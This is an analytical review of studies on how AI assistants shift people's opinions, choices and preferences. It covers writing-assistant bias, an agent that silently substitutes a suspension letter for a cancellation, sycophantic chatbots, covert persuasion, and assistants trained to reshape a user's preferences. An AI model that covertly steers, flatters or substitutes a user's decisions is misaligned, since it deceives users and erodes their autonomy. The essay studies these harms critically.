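Many experiments on AI advice can't test whether an AI has more influence when it speaks first, because they use only one order. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), for instance, participants made moral decisions after hearing the answer of a supposed AI, which was really a set of robotic voice recordings played by a hidden assistant. This design can show whether people conform to an AI, but testing the effect of order would require another group who answered before hearing it.

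In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared answering before and after seeing an AI's answer, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the research on choice. Having already answered helps people resist bad advice, but it also makes them resist good advice because they have a choice to defend. Deciding first is therefore not a neutral way to find out what someone really thinks, which matters for any remedy that makes people pause or answer before the AI does.

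Committing first also gives only partial protection. In Rahman and colleagues' investment experiment, every participant ranked the three companies before seeing the model's argument, and more than a quarter of those given a plain, impersonal argument still changed their ranking. They had made their first ranking in private and had no reason to stick to it. Someone who has told her friends which phone she is buying would probably be harder to persuade.

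### Writing suggestions that supply an opinion

People often find out what they think by writing it down. A writing assistant that finishes their sentences can suggest an opinion before they have formed one.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue one side. Another 500 people judged the posts and found that the assistant had affected the opinions in them. The writers' answers to a survey afterwards had also shifted towards the assistant's side.

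The second result has several possible explanations. The suggestions may have contained arguments that were new to the writers. The writers may have persuaded themselves by putting the arguments into words, or they may have wanted their survey answers to match what they had just written. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested the first explanation in later experiments on several social issues by giving some people the same suggestions as plain text to read. Writing with the assistant shifted attitudes more than reading the text did, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Warning people that the assistant was biased, either before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift.

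A warning may fail because writers don't feel that the assistant is imposing anything on them. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with an assistant whose suggestions leaned towards praise or criticism. Writers whose opinion of the film matched the leaning did not notice it. One thought the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad. Writers whose opinions differed did notice the leaning, but some still drifted towards it, and one said the review would have been more positive without the suggestions.

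*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Writers used their own judgement and accepted only ideas they agreed with, but those ideas came from the assistant. They then reworked the ideas in their own tone and with their own experiences, which made the result feel like theirs. The paper describes its work as "not strictly causal", but its account matches the experiments. It also shows why asking writers whether they agree with what they wrote would reveal very little. Most people can agree with several arguments on each side of a question, so an assistant can shift the balance of an essay without suggesting anything the writer rejects.

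An assistant can also overstate the opinions a writer already has. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were which. With AI help, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent, more positive and socially more privileged. They objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when the researchers made them aware of the distortions. When the researchers used these data to reduce the distortions that writers disliked, the writers accepted the text less often.

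Röttger and colleagues' experiment concerns how writers appear to others, so it does not show that the writers' opinions became stronger. But a person who has posted a paragraph more forceful than her opinion has made a public commitment, and her friends may ask her to defend it, which could strengthen her opinion. Some of the Swedish voters seem to have adopted answers they never gave in a similar way. A study would need to follow writers over a longer period to find out whether this happens to them.

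### Defaults and agents that choose first

A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 tests of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research, though results varied widely between studies. Keeping a default takes no effort. People may also read it as a recommendation, or feel that they already own the preselected option and would lose something by changing it.

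Most tests in that literature used a single default for everyone. An AI system can set a different default for each person, based on a prediction of what she will accept. An agent can also compare the products itself and present a completed order. Ruth then has to decide only whether to approve one phone, which is easier than choosing among several but may never prompt her to think about repairs.

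*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) provides the best available evidence on how closely people check an agent's work. Participants set out to send a cancellation letter with an AI's help. When the assistant did as they asked, 88.3% sent one. In another group of 60, the assistant substituted a letter that only asked for a suspension. Forty-five people sent the substitute, seven sent a real cancellation and eight sent nothing. The share who sent some letter was almost the same in both groups, so a company that counted completed tasks would not have noticed the substitution.

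The researchers asked about people's intentions only after they had sent the letter, so it is unclear how many overlooked the change and how many noticed it and decided that a suspension would do. Both are failures, but people who overlooked the change still want to cancel and will be annoyed when the next bill arrives, whereas those who accepted it have made a small concession and may by then be justifying it.

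There is even less evidence on how agents affect preferences, and the research on choice supports two different predictions. In Sharot and colleagues' experiment, people did not come to like a destination more when they believed a computer had picked it. If that carries over to shopping, Ruth should become less attached to a phone that an agent buys unprompted than to one she picks herself. But most agents ask for approval, and pressing "confirm" may be enough to make the choice feel like hers. An experiment could test this by giving people the same product in three ways: they pick it themselves, they approve an agent's pick, or the agent simply orders it. Everyone would then be offered a free exchange a month later.

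### Acting as if already predicted

The commitments so far began with something people did or believed they had done. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested what happens when people hear that an AI has already predicted their choice. They ran four studies, with 1,305 people in total, based on *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

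Each participant saw two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. Participants did not know the prediction, but they knew it was already fixed and that nothing they did could change what was in Box B.

| AI's earlier prediction | Takes only Box B | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
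| She will take only Box B | $3 | $4 |
| She will take both | $0 | $1 |

In each row, taking both boxes pays a dollar more. The argument for taking only Box B is that, if the AI predicts well, people who do so will mostly find $3 and people who take both will mostly find Box B empty. Philosophers call the argument for taking both boxes *causal* reasoning because it is based on what the choice can bring about, and the argument for taking only Box B *evidential* because it is based on the choice as evidence of what the AI predicted.

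In the first study, 41% of people gave up the guaranteed dollar when they heard an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, with 601 people, the figures were 45% for the AI and 15.3% for a random generator. Some participants in that study first chatted with GPT-4.1, which asked about their attitude to risk and ended by saying it knew what they would do. The chat made no detectable difference, with 42% of this group giving up the dollar.

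Across both studies, the AI's supposed prediction raised the share of people who gave up the dollar from about 18% to 43%. The odds, meaning the number who gave it up divided by the number who didn't, rose by a factor of 3.39, which exaggerates the change in shares. Naito and Shirado calculate that this behaviour cut earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, compared with a group in which everybody takes both boxes. Everyone who leaves Box A loses exactly a dollar, which is a quarter of the $4 they could have had if Box B was full and all of the $1 they could have had if it was empty. Some people left the dollar behind even with a random wheel, so the AI accounts for somewhat more than half of the loss.

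No AI predicted anything in these studies. In the first, the program filled Box B for everybody in the AI group. Participants had no information about the AI's accuracy, yet those in the second study guessed on average that it would be right about 62% of the time. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) criticizes a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which used a computer program as the predictor, because participants' belief in the program was not well founded. The same is true of these studies. That is a weakness for studying Newcomb's problem, but it makes the result interesting for AI, because the label alone gave the system unearned authority.

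It is less certain that the label made people reason evidentially. If p is the chance that the prediction is right, that argument favours taking only Box B when

3p > 1 + 3(1 − p), which means p > 2/3

The average guess of 62% is below two thirds. At that accuracy, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 on average and taking both boxes is worth $2.14, so the typical participant should have taken both under either kind of reasoning. People who took only Box B didn't trust the AI's accuracy detectably more than people who took both. Some of those who took only Box B said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI expected, which is a mistake because anyone who fools the AI that way gets nothing. Naito and Shirado's statistical model favours a mixture of the two kinds of reasoning, but they acknowledge that it doesn't decisively show a shift towards the evidential kind.

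In the third study, 303 people considered three imagined situations. In one, they must decide whether to accept another job interview after a company has already decided whether to hire them, based on a prediction of whether they will attend interviews elsewhere. Across the three situations, 10.6% gave up the sure benefit when there was no prediction, 26.7% did when an AI had made one, and 36.6% did when human experts had. The effect isn't specific to AI, and was somewhat larger with human experts. Some of the written explanations suggest simple confusion. One person expected the AI to screen out anyone who applied for two tasks instead of one, as if the decision had not already been made.

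The fourth study repeated the box game for five rounds with 201 people, who learned after each round what the AI had predicted and what they had won. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half, that they would take both. The first group's behaviour hardly changed. In the second group, people who took only Box B kept finding it empty, and the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6% by the last round. That was still twice the 15.3% found with the random generator in the second study, though those participants had played only once.

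Because more people in the second group now took both boxes, as the AI had "predicted", its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% while its predictions stayed the same. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came entirely from people learning to avoid an empty box, which moved them back towards what most people do when nobody claims to have predicted their choice. In the group where the AI predicted the unusual choice, its accuracy did not improve. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%, but a company that looked only at the accuracy figure could wrongly conclude that its model of its users was improving every round.

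## What do weeks of AI use do to people's preferences and beliefs?

Most experiments on chat assistants last less than an hour. They can show that a conversation changed someone's answer, but not whether the change lasts or whether a hundred more conversations would make it bigger. Several trials published in 2026 followed people for five days to eight weeks. Nearly all participants used an AI throughout, so these trials mostly compare one kind of AI use with another. They provide much less evidence about how the same people would have changed without AI.

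### Choosing AI for personal conversations

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, in which researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, people answered whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human, so they could say yes to both. Among the 981 people analyzed, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

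| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People who discussed non-personal topics with ChatGPT every day hardly changed in how much they wanted to confide in it, so daily use alone was not enough to create that desire. Compared with them, people in the other two groups became more willing to choose AI. Only the group that discussed personal topics became reliably less willing to choose a human.

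Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. The results from the open-ended group make this less clear. Its preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's, though a language model classified only 9.6% of its conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. A few such conversations may be enough to shift preferences, or people may warm to confiding in an assistant more when they choose when to do it.

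The groups also differed at the start. In the personal group, 31.6% already said they would choose AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. With roughly 330 people in each, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the analysis, so the groups may have lost different kinds of people. Shi and colleagues still found a larger shift in the personal group after adjusting for starting preferences, but that adjustment can't correct for every difference that dropout might have caused.

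They also looked for features of the conversations that correlated with the shift, and found that people whose assistant validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. The validation could have caused the shift or resulted from it, because people who are already warming to ChatGPT probably tell it more about their feelings, which gives it more to validate.

In shorter experiments by the same researchers, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or with another participant, a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their preference. Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference held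 even among people who had originally asked for a human.

Shi and colleagues call this *path dependence*, meaning that earlier experiences or choices affect later ones. Most of the gap of nearly 25 points came from people becoming more willing to talk to humans. According to the published group sizes, 67.7% of those who talked to an AI had asked for one at the start, as had 62.2% of those who talked to a human. So the share choosing AI rose by about 2 points after a conversation with AI and fell by about 17 points after a conversation with a stranger. Participants found the strangers much less judgemental than they had expected, which may explain the fall.

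People rated conversations with AI more highly than conversations with a human only if they had asked for AI, although a language model judged the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not they had. People who wanted a human and got a chatbot generally didn't enjoy the conversation more than people enjoyed talking to a stranger, but they were still more likely to choose AI the next time.

### Agreement, memory and repetition

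How much an assistant agrees with people and how much it remembers could both affect how attached they become. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of agreement by giving GPT-4o different instructions. A *sycophantic* version affirmed whatever view the user expressed, a neutral version gave several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging version questioned the user's reasoning. The 1,364 participants either had 12 conversations with one of these assistants over three weeks or were in a control group that had none.

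All the conversations were about doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because automatic agreement could do the most harm there. People still leaned towards asking close friends and family for advice, but the gap between them and the AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one, a small effect of about 0.19 standard deviations (SD). The smaller gap was associated with feeling understood by the assistant, but not with feeling more certain about what to do.

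This difference appeared early and persisted for the rest of the three weeks, with little sign of growth. People did feel slightly more understood by the sycophantic and neutral assistants as the weeks passed, even though neither kept any memory of earlier conversations.

The comparison probably exaggerates what would happen if an ordinary assistant became more sycophantic. Language models tend to agree with people, so the researchers added a second step to remove approving language from the neutral assistant's replies. Most commercial assistants probably fall between the two versions. People may also seek out the sycophantic version. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best or was easiest to talk to.

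A chatbot's memory of its user seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had summaries of the person's earlier conversations, a second had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

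People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful. Neither kind of personalisation made these ratings rise reliably faster. After the five days, people were also more accepting of befriending a chatbot or telling it intimate things. Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of the change to repeated exposure. That is reasonable, but because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial can't rule out other effects of taking part, such as getting used to answering the same questions every day.

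Personalisation did change some things. The number of personal details people shared rose faster among those using the chatbot with a memory, though they didn't report opening up more than others did. On the first day, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the plain version, which had no instructions to personalise. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that those instructions may explain the difference.

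The DeepMind trial's results are compatible with the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which a model got more people to change their rankings when it used personal facts to argue for a particular answer. The DeepMind trial mainly measured how people felt about a chatbot and its advice, and remembering personal facts could help a chatbot persuade people even if it does little to make them feel close to it.

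### Effects on human relationships

Someone who gets used to confiding in an assistant might confide less in other people. In the 28-day trial, the share of the personal group who would choose a human fell by 10.3 percentage points, although 72.3% still would. Ibrahim and colleagues found that satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 among people who used the sycophantic assistant and 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others and felt about equally understood by them.

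One possible explanation is that people compare their friends with the AI. Users of the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, while for users of the sycophantic assistant the gap was 0.13 points. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. Consistent with this, an earlier experiment by the same team found that after a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

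But it is unclear whether the sycophantic assistant made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more satisfied. Comparing both with the group that had no AI could have answered this, but that group completed surveys only at the beginning and end, and the analysis used weekly data. Ibrahim and colleagues had also listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this finding needs replication more than their main results do.

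In the DeepMind trial, people who used the plain chatbot or the one that remembered past conversations became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a file of facts seems more like a machine than one that remembers past conversations, and so is less of a substitute for a friend. This guess doesn't explain why the plain chatbot, which remembered nothing, had much the same effect as the one with a memory.

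All of these findings rely on self-reports. Nobody recorded whom participants phoned when something went wrong, and each trial's last measurement came as the AI use ended. Ruth may say after a month that she would discuss a family argument with her assistant, but still ring her sister when one happens.

### What people ask for outside experiments

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to see what people do when researchers aren't paying them to talk to an AI. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic and the other two at the University of Toronto.

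They define someone as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose someone who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express her position, her action no longer fits her values, even though her beliefs and values haven't changed. Changes in behaviour or skill don't count as disempowerment by themselves. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device is no less empowered under this definition.

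A transcript rarely shows what someone believed or valued beforehand, so Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A Claude model rated this potential from none to severe in each conversation, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for instance when Claude confirmed someone's theory that others were persecuting him. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. With less severe cases included, the overall rate was close to zero in conversations about software and about 9.5% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

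Claude seldom pushed these users towards anything. They asked whether a partner was toxic or what to write to an ex, and Claude gave them a verdict or a finished message. Some appeared to send the messages unchanged and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues argue that such episodes compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs. For example, someone who drops a friend because of bad advice loses a person who might have questioned the next piece of bad advice. This is plausible, but the researchers analysed single conversations and couldn't follow anyone from one to the next. The severe belief cases are almost certainly spread unevenly. Anthropic reports that these patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on emotional decisions, so a small group may have many such conversations while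 most people have none. If the cases were spread evenly, a person who had ten conversations a week would have one about every two and a half years.

The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This doesn't show that individual users became more dependent, because different people may have started leaving ratings, or people may have become more willing to discuss private matters with an AI.

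Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval dropped below average once users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had drafted, but people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs kept rating their conversations favourably. Training an assistant on immediate ratings would therefore reward some conversations that users later regret. Collecting ratings later would still miss people who never discover that they were wrong.

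### Hidden argument and open argument

Unlike these studies, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave an assistant a position to promote over several weeks. The study randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the hidden aim. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind.

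Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, so a difference of 0.034 SD would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Researchers assign participants to an openly persuasive conversation, but a chatbot can't force its users into one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had earlier made a similar distinction between receiving a message and accepting it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Experiments usually guarantee that people receive the message, so they measure only whether people accept it.

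This could explain why AI does so well in persuasion tests without obviously transforming politics. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed more minds than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments. In the Hackenburg study, the AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A covert chatbot has little chance to use this advantage if it has to slip its argument into an answer about something else.

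Timing may also explain part of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect was probably fresh when the researchers measured it, while some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of a persuasive conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same share of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect remained, it would be about 0.14 SD, still four times the covert effect.

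The experiment covers one policy, and the chatbot argued only when the topic arose, so someone who never mentioned economic policy would have heard no argument. The result therefore measures the effect of having a biased chatbot for eight weeks, not of hearing eight weeks of argument. That is useful to a government worried about a company secretly biasing its assistant. But people may ask about their health, relationships or shopping far more often than about a particular economic policy, and a biased assistant would have more chances to argue on those subjects.

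The chatbot also always argued against what the person already thought. The limited evidence suggests that pushing people further in the direction they already lean is no easier. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but it found no sign that an AI could make them more confident.

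Covert influence can be strong when people ask an assistant for help with a decision. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, models that hid their intent still sold far more sponsored books than placement alone did. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several judgement calls, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists, who didn't know this, followed the agent on 86% of these decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

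The bookshop's customers and the specialists had asked for help with the question on which the AI had a hidden preference, so it was certain to have an opportunity to promote that preference. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot hid its preference and also had few opportunities to argue for it, so the experiment can't show how much each of these weakened the effect. A version in which the chatbot argued just as rarely but openly would help to separate them. An assistant that leans towards camera phones may have little effect on Ruth when she asks about recipes but a large effect when she asks which phone to buy.

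### Do small effects add up?

An effect of 0.034 SD over eight weeks might still matter if it kept growing for years. Whether it does depends on how quickly earlier effects fade. A simple model is

x(t+1) = (1 − d) · x(t) + e

Here x(t) is how far someone's attitude has moved by week t, e is the push from each new week of use, and d is the share of the existing shift that fades in a week. Suppose, for illustration, that e is 0.01 SD and d is 0.1. Starting from zero, the shift is 0.01 SD after one week, 0.019 after two and 0.057 after eight. It never exceeds 0.1 SD, because at that level the amount that fades each week, a tenth of 0.1, would equal the new push of 0.01. In general, the ceiling is e/d.

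The next table keeps e at 0.01 SD a week and changes only the rate of fading. These figures are also illustrative.

| Share that fades each week (d) | After 8 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 0.1 | 0.06 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 0.01 | 0.08 SD | 0.41 SD | 0.93 SD | 1 SD |
| 0 | 0.08 SD | 0.52 SD | 2.60 SD | None |

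When d is near zero, almost every push is permanent, so small effects do add up. The largest result is at most twice the smallest after eight weeks, but about 50 times the smallest after five years. Researchers who measure attitudes only at the end of an eight-week trial therefore can't distinguish a harmless effect from one that will eventually be very large.

The result from Velez and colleagues fits all of these possibilities. If the covert chatbot had the same effect every week and none of it faded, the shift of 0.034 SD after eight weeks would grow to about 0.22 SD after a year. If a tenth of the accumulated shift faded each week, it would level off at about 0.06 SD, and if a fifth faded, at about 0.04 SD.

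Evidence on political conversations supports the faster rates of fading. If 36% to 42% of an effect remains after a month, about a fifth fades each week. The researcher David Rand gives similar figures in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a news report on two sets of experiments, with about half of the effect remaining after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. If d is 0.2, steady use could produce at most five times the effect of a single week.

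But effects may not fade at a constant rate. Someone may forget most of an argument within days and remember one striking fact for life. Suppose that nine tenths of each weekly push of 0.01 SD disappears and the rest is permanent. The permanent part would add up to only 0.05 SD in a year, but to about 0.5 SD in ten years if the pushes continued and were always in the same direction.

The push may also grow as people change. The path dependence in Shi and colleagues' experiments suggests that someone who has started to prefer AI for personal matters then uses it more. If so, each week's push will depend on how far she has already moved. Adding a term f · x(t) to the model represents this, and the ceiling becomes e/(d − f). With e at 0.01, d at 0.1 and f at 0.05, the ceiling doubles to 0.2 SD. If f is as large as d, there is no ceiling. Habits can keep an effect going, as newly followed accounts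 seemed to on X, so the rate at which people forget a single political argument may be a poor guide to how long a daily habit of confiding in an assistant will last.

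## By whose preferences should a change be judged?

People who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT for 28 days became more willing to confide in an AI. Some of them might have been unhappy to learn of this change in advance but glad of it afterward. We can measure how far their preferences moved and still not know which reaction we should use to judge the change.

Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper on changing preferences with a case of this kind. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier request or her current one.

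In a second version, the assistant helped change her mind. Its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice now eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the original instruction would be horrified.

### Normative ambiguity

Invented numbers can make the disagreement exact. While Alice worries about her health, she rates a week of healthy eating at 5 and a week of fast food at −5. Once she has stopped worrying, she rates a healthy week at −2 and a week of fast food at 8. Without an assistant, she would keep worrying and eat healthily for five weeks out of ten. With an assistant that refuses to order fast food, she would eat healthily for all ten. With an assistant that soothes her, she would eat fast food for all ten and stop worrying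 after the first.

| Who rates the ten weeks | Assistant refuses | Assistant soothes | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried Alice | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Relaxed Alice | −20 | 80 | 30 |
| Alice as she feels each week | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Alice as she is at the end | 50 | 80 | 0 |

Worried Alice's best plan is ten healthy weeks, and relaxed Alice's is ten weeks of fast food. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In their notation, no policy π achieves, for every θ in Θ, the maximum of

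E_π [ Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

θ is a state of mind, which includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences. Θ is the set of all states of mind that some policy could produce, and R_θ is the rating a person in state θ would give the system's action a_t in situation s_t. Better data about Alice would not remove the ambiguity, because the model already assumes complete knowledge of how both Alices would rate everything and what turns one into the other.

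Two more of their examples help test the possible answers. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate the life. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is tired and would object.

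### Judging from one point in time

An assistant that goes by Alice's *initial* preferences refuses to order fast food and has no reason to soothe her. But if her doctor finds that she was never ill and she sensibly stops worrying, the assistant will still refuse. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, meaning that a system unnaturally keeps someone in one set of preferences. They adapted the term from discussions of whole societies getting stuck with one set of values. The same could happen to Bob, who is converted by conspiracy theories. If he had already believed them when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and would win him back if he lost interest. Retraining the system on his latest preferences might not help, because by then he would ask for more.

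An assistant that judges changes by a person's initial preferences can also change that person. Derek starts out wanting to be a poet, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

If we judge each week by how Alice feels *that week*, soothing her wins by 67 to 50. This standard can even favour something that a person objects to in every state of mind. Suppose someone rates a step at 5 if the system leaves her alone and 0 if it influences her. Being influenced puts her in a mood in which she rates those options at 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both moods, and leaving her alone for ten steps scores 50. But influencing her for nine steps and leaving her alone for the tenth scores 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. Adding up the ratings assumes that a 20 in one mood is worth four times a 5 in the other, and she may not agree.

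Judging a change by people's *final* preferences is attractive if people grow wiser with time, but it ignores every objection they raised along the way. This standard favours soothing Alice by 80 to 50. With Derek, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, so that his old ambition returns by the end and he approves of the whole plan. Developers come close to this standard when they train an assistant on the ratings people give after reading its answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why assistants flatter people.

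### Asking every self, or removing the system

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal gives every reachable self a veto. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if each of them rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ is the expected total rating from state of mind θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the proposal picks one that can't be improved for one self without becoming worse for another. The combined standard is called ParetoUD.

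It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook would have preferred cooking and Taylor the teacher would have preferred teaching, but both agree with undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. It works less well for Alice. Relaxed Alice rates refusing at −20 and having no assistant at 30, so she vetoes refusing, while worried Alice vetoes soothing. The assistant can do nothing for her, because one of them objects to any plan with more healthy weeks than she would manage alone and the other objects to any plan with fewer.

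Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in practice. They overstate the point when they add that inaction always meets the standard, since Taylor's case shows that inaction can pass the veto and still be worse than another option. I think a stranger problem is that the veto extends to selves who never come to exist, so a system that could turn Alice into a compulsive gambler would need the gambler's approval before helping her with her diet.

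Another option is to judge by the preferences Alice would have had without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggested that changes that would have happened anyway could count as safe. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users would respond to new recommenders, and it worked well in simulation. But Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that the method defines a natural change as what would happen if people saw random recommendations. That baseline still includes a feed, so it doesn't show what Alice would have preferred without one.

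This standard also assumes that a person's preferences would develop well without the system's influence. Worried Alice would have kept worrying, so under this standard the assistant should refuse to order the burgers. If advertising would have relaxed her anyway, it should order them. Kanwal and Tran accept that such a baseline is insufficient when someone's existing path involves addiction or discrimination, and suggest that it might be better to compare an educational system with a human tutor.

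The table lists all eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, and shows how each would affect Derek, and Diana if she starts out tired.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Derek | Diana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Leaves him alone | Nudges her | Rewards changing people into easier raters |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Pushes him, then stops | Nudges her | Ignores all earlier objections |
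| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Pushes him | Leaves her alone | Lock-in, and possible later misery |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | Pushes him | Leaves her alone | Cannot improve on the natural course and may still push people |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but preferences must follow their natural course | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Often permits little beyond inaction |
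| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Pushes him | Leaves her alone | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set, such as those of a calm, informed self | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push people away from that self |
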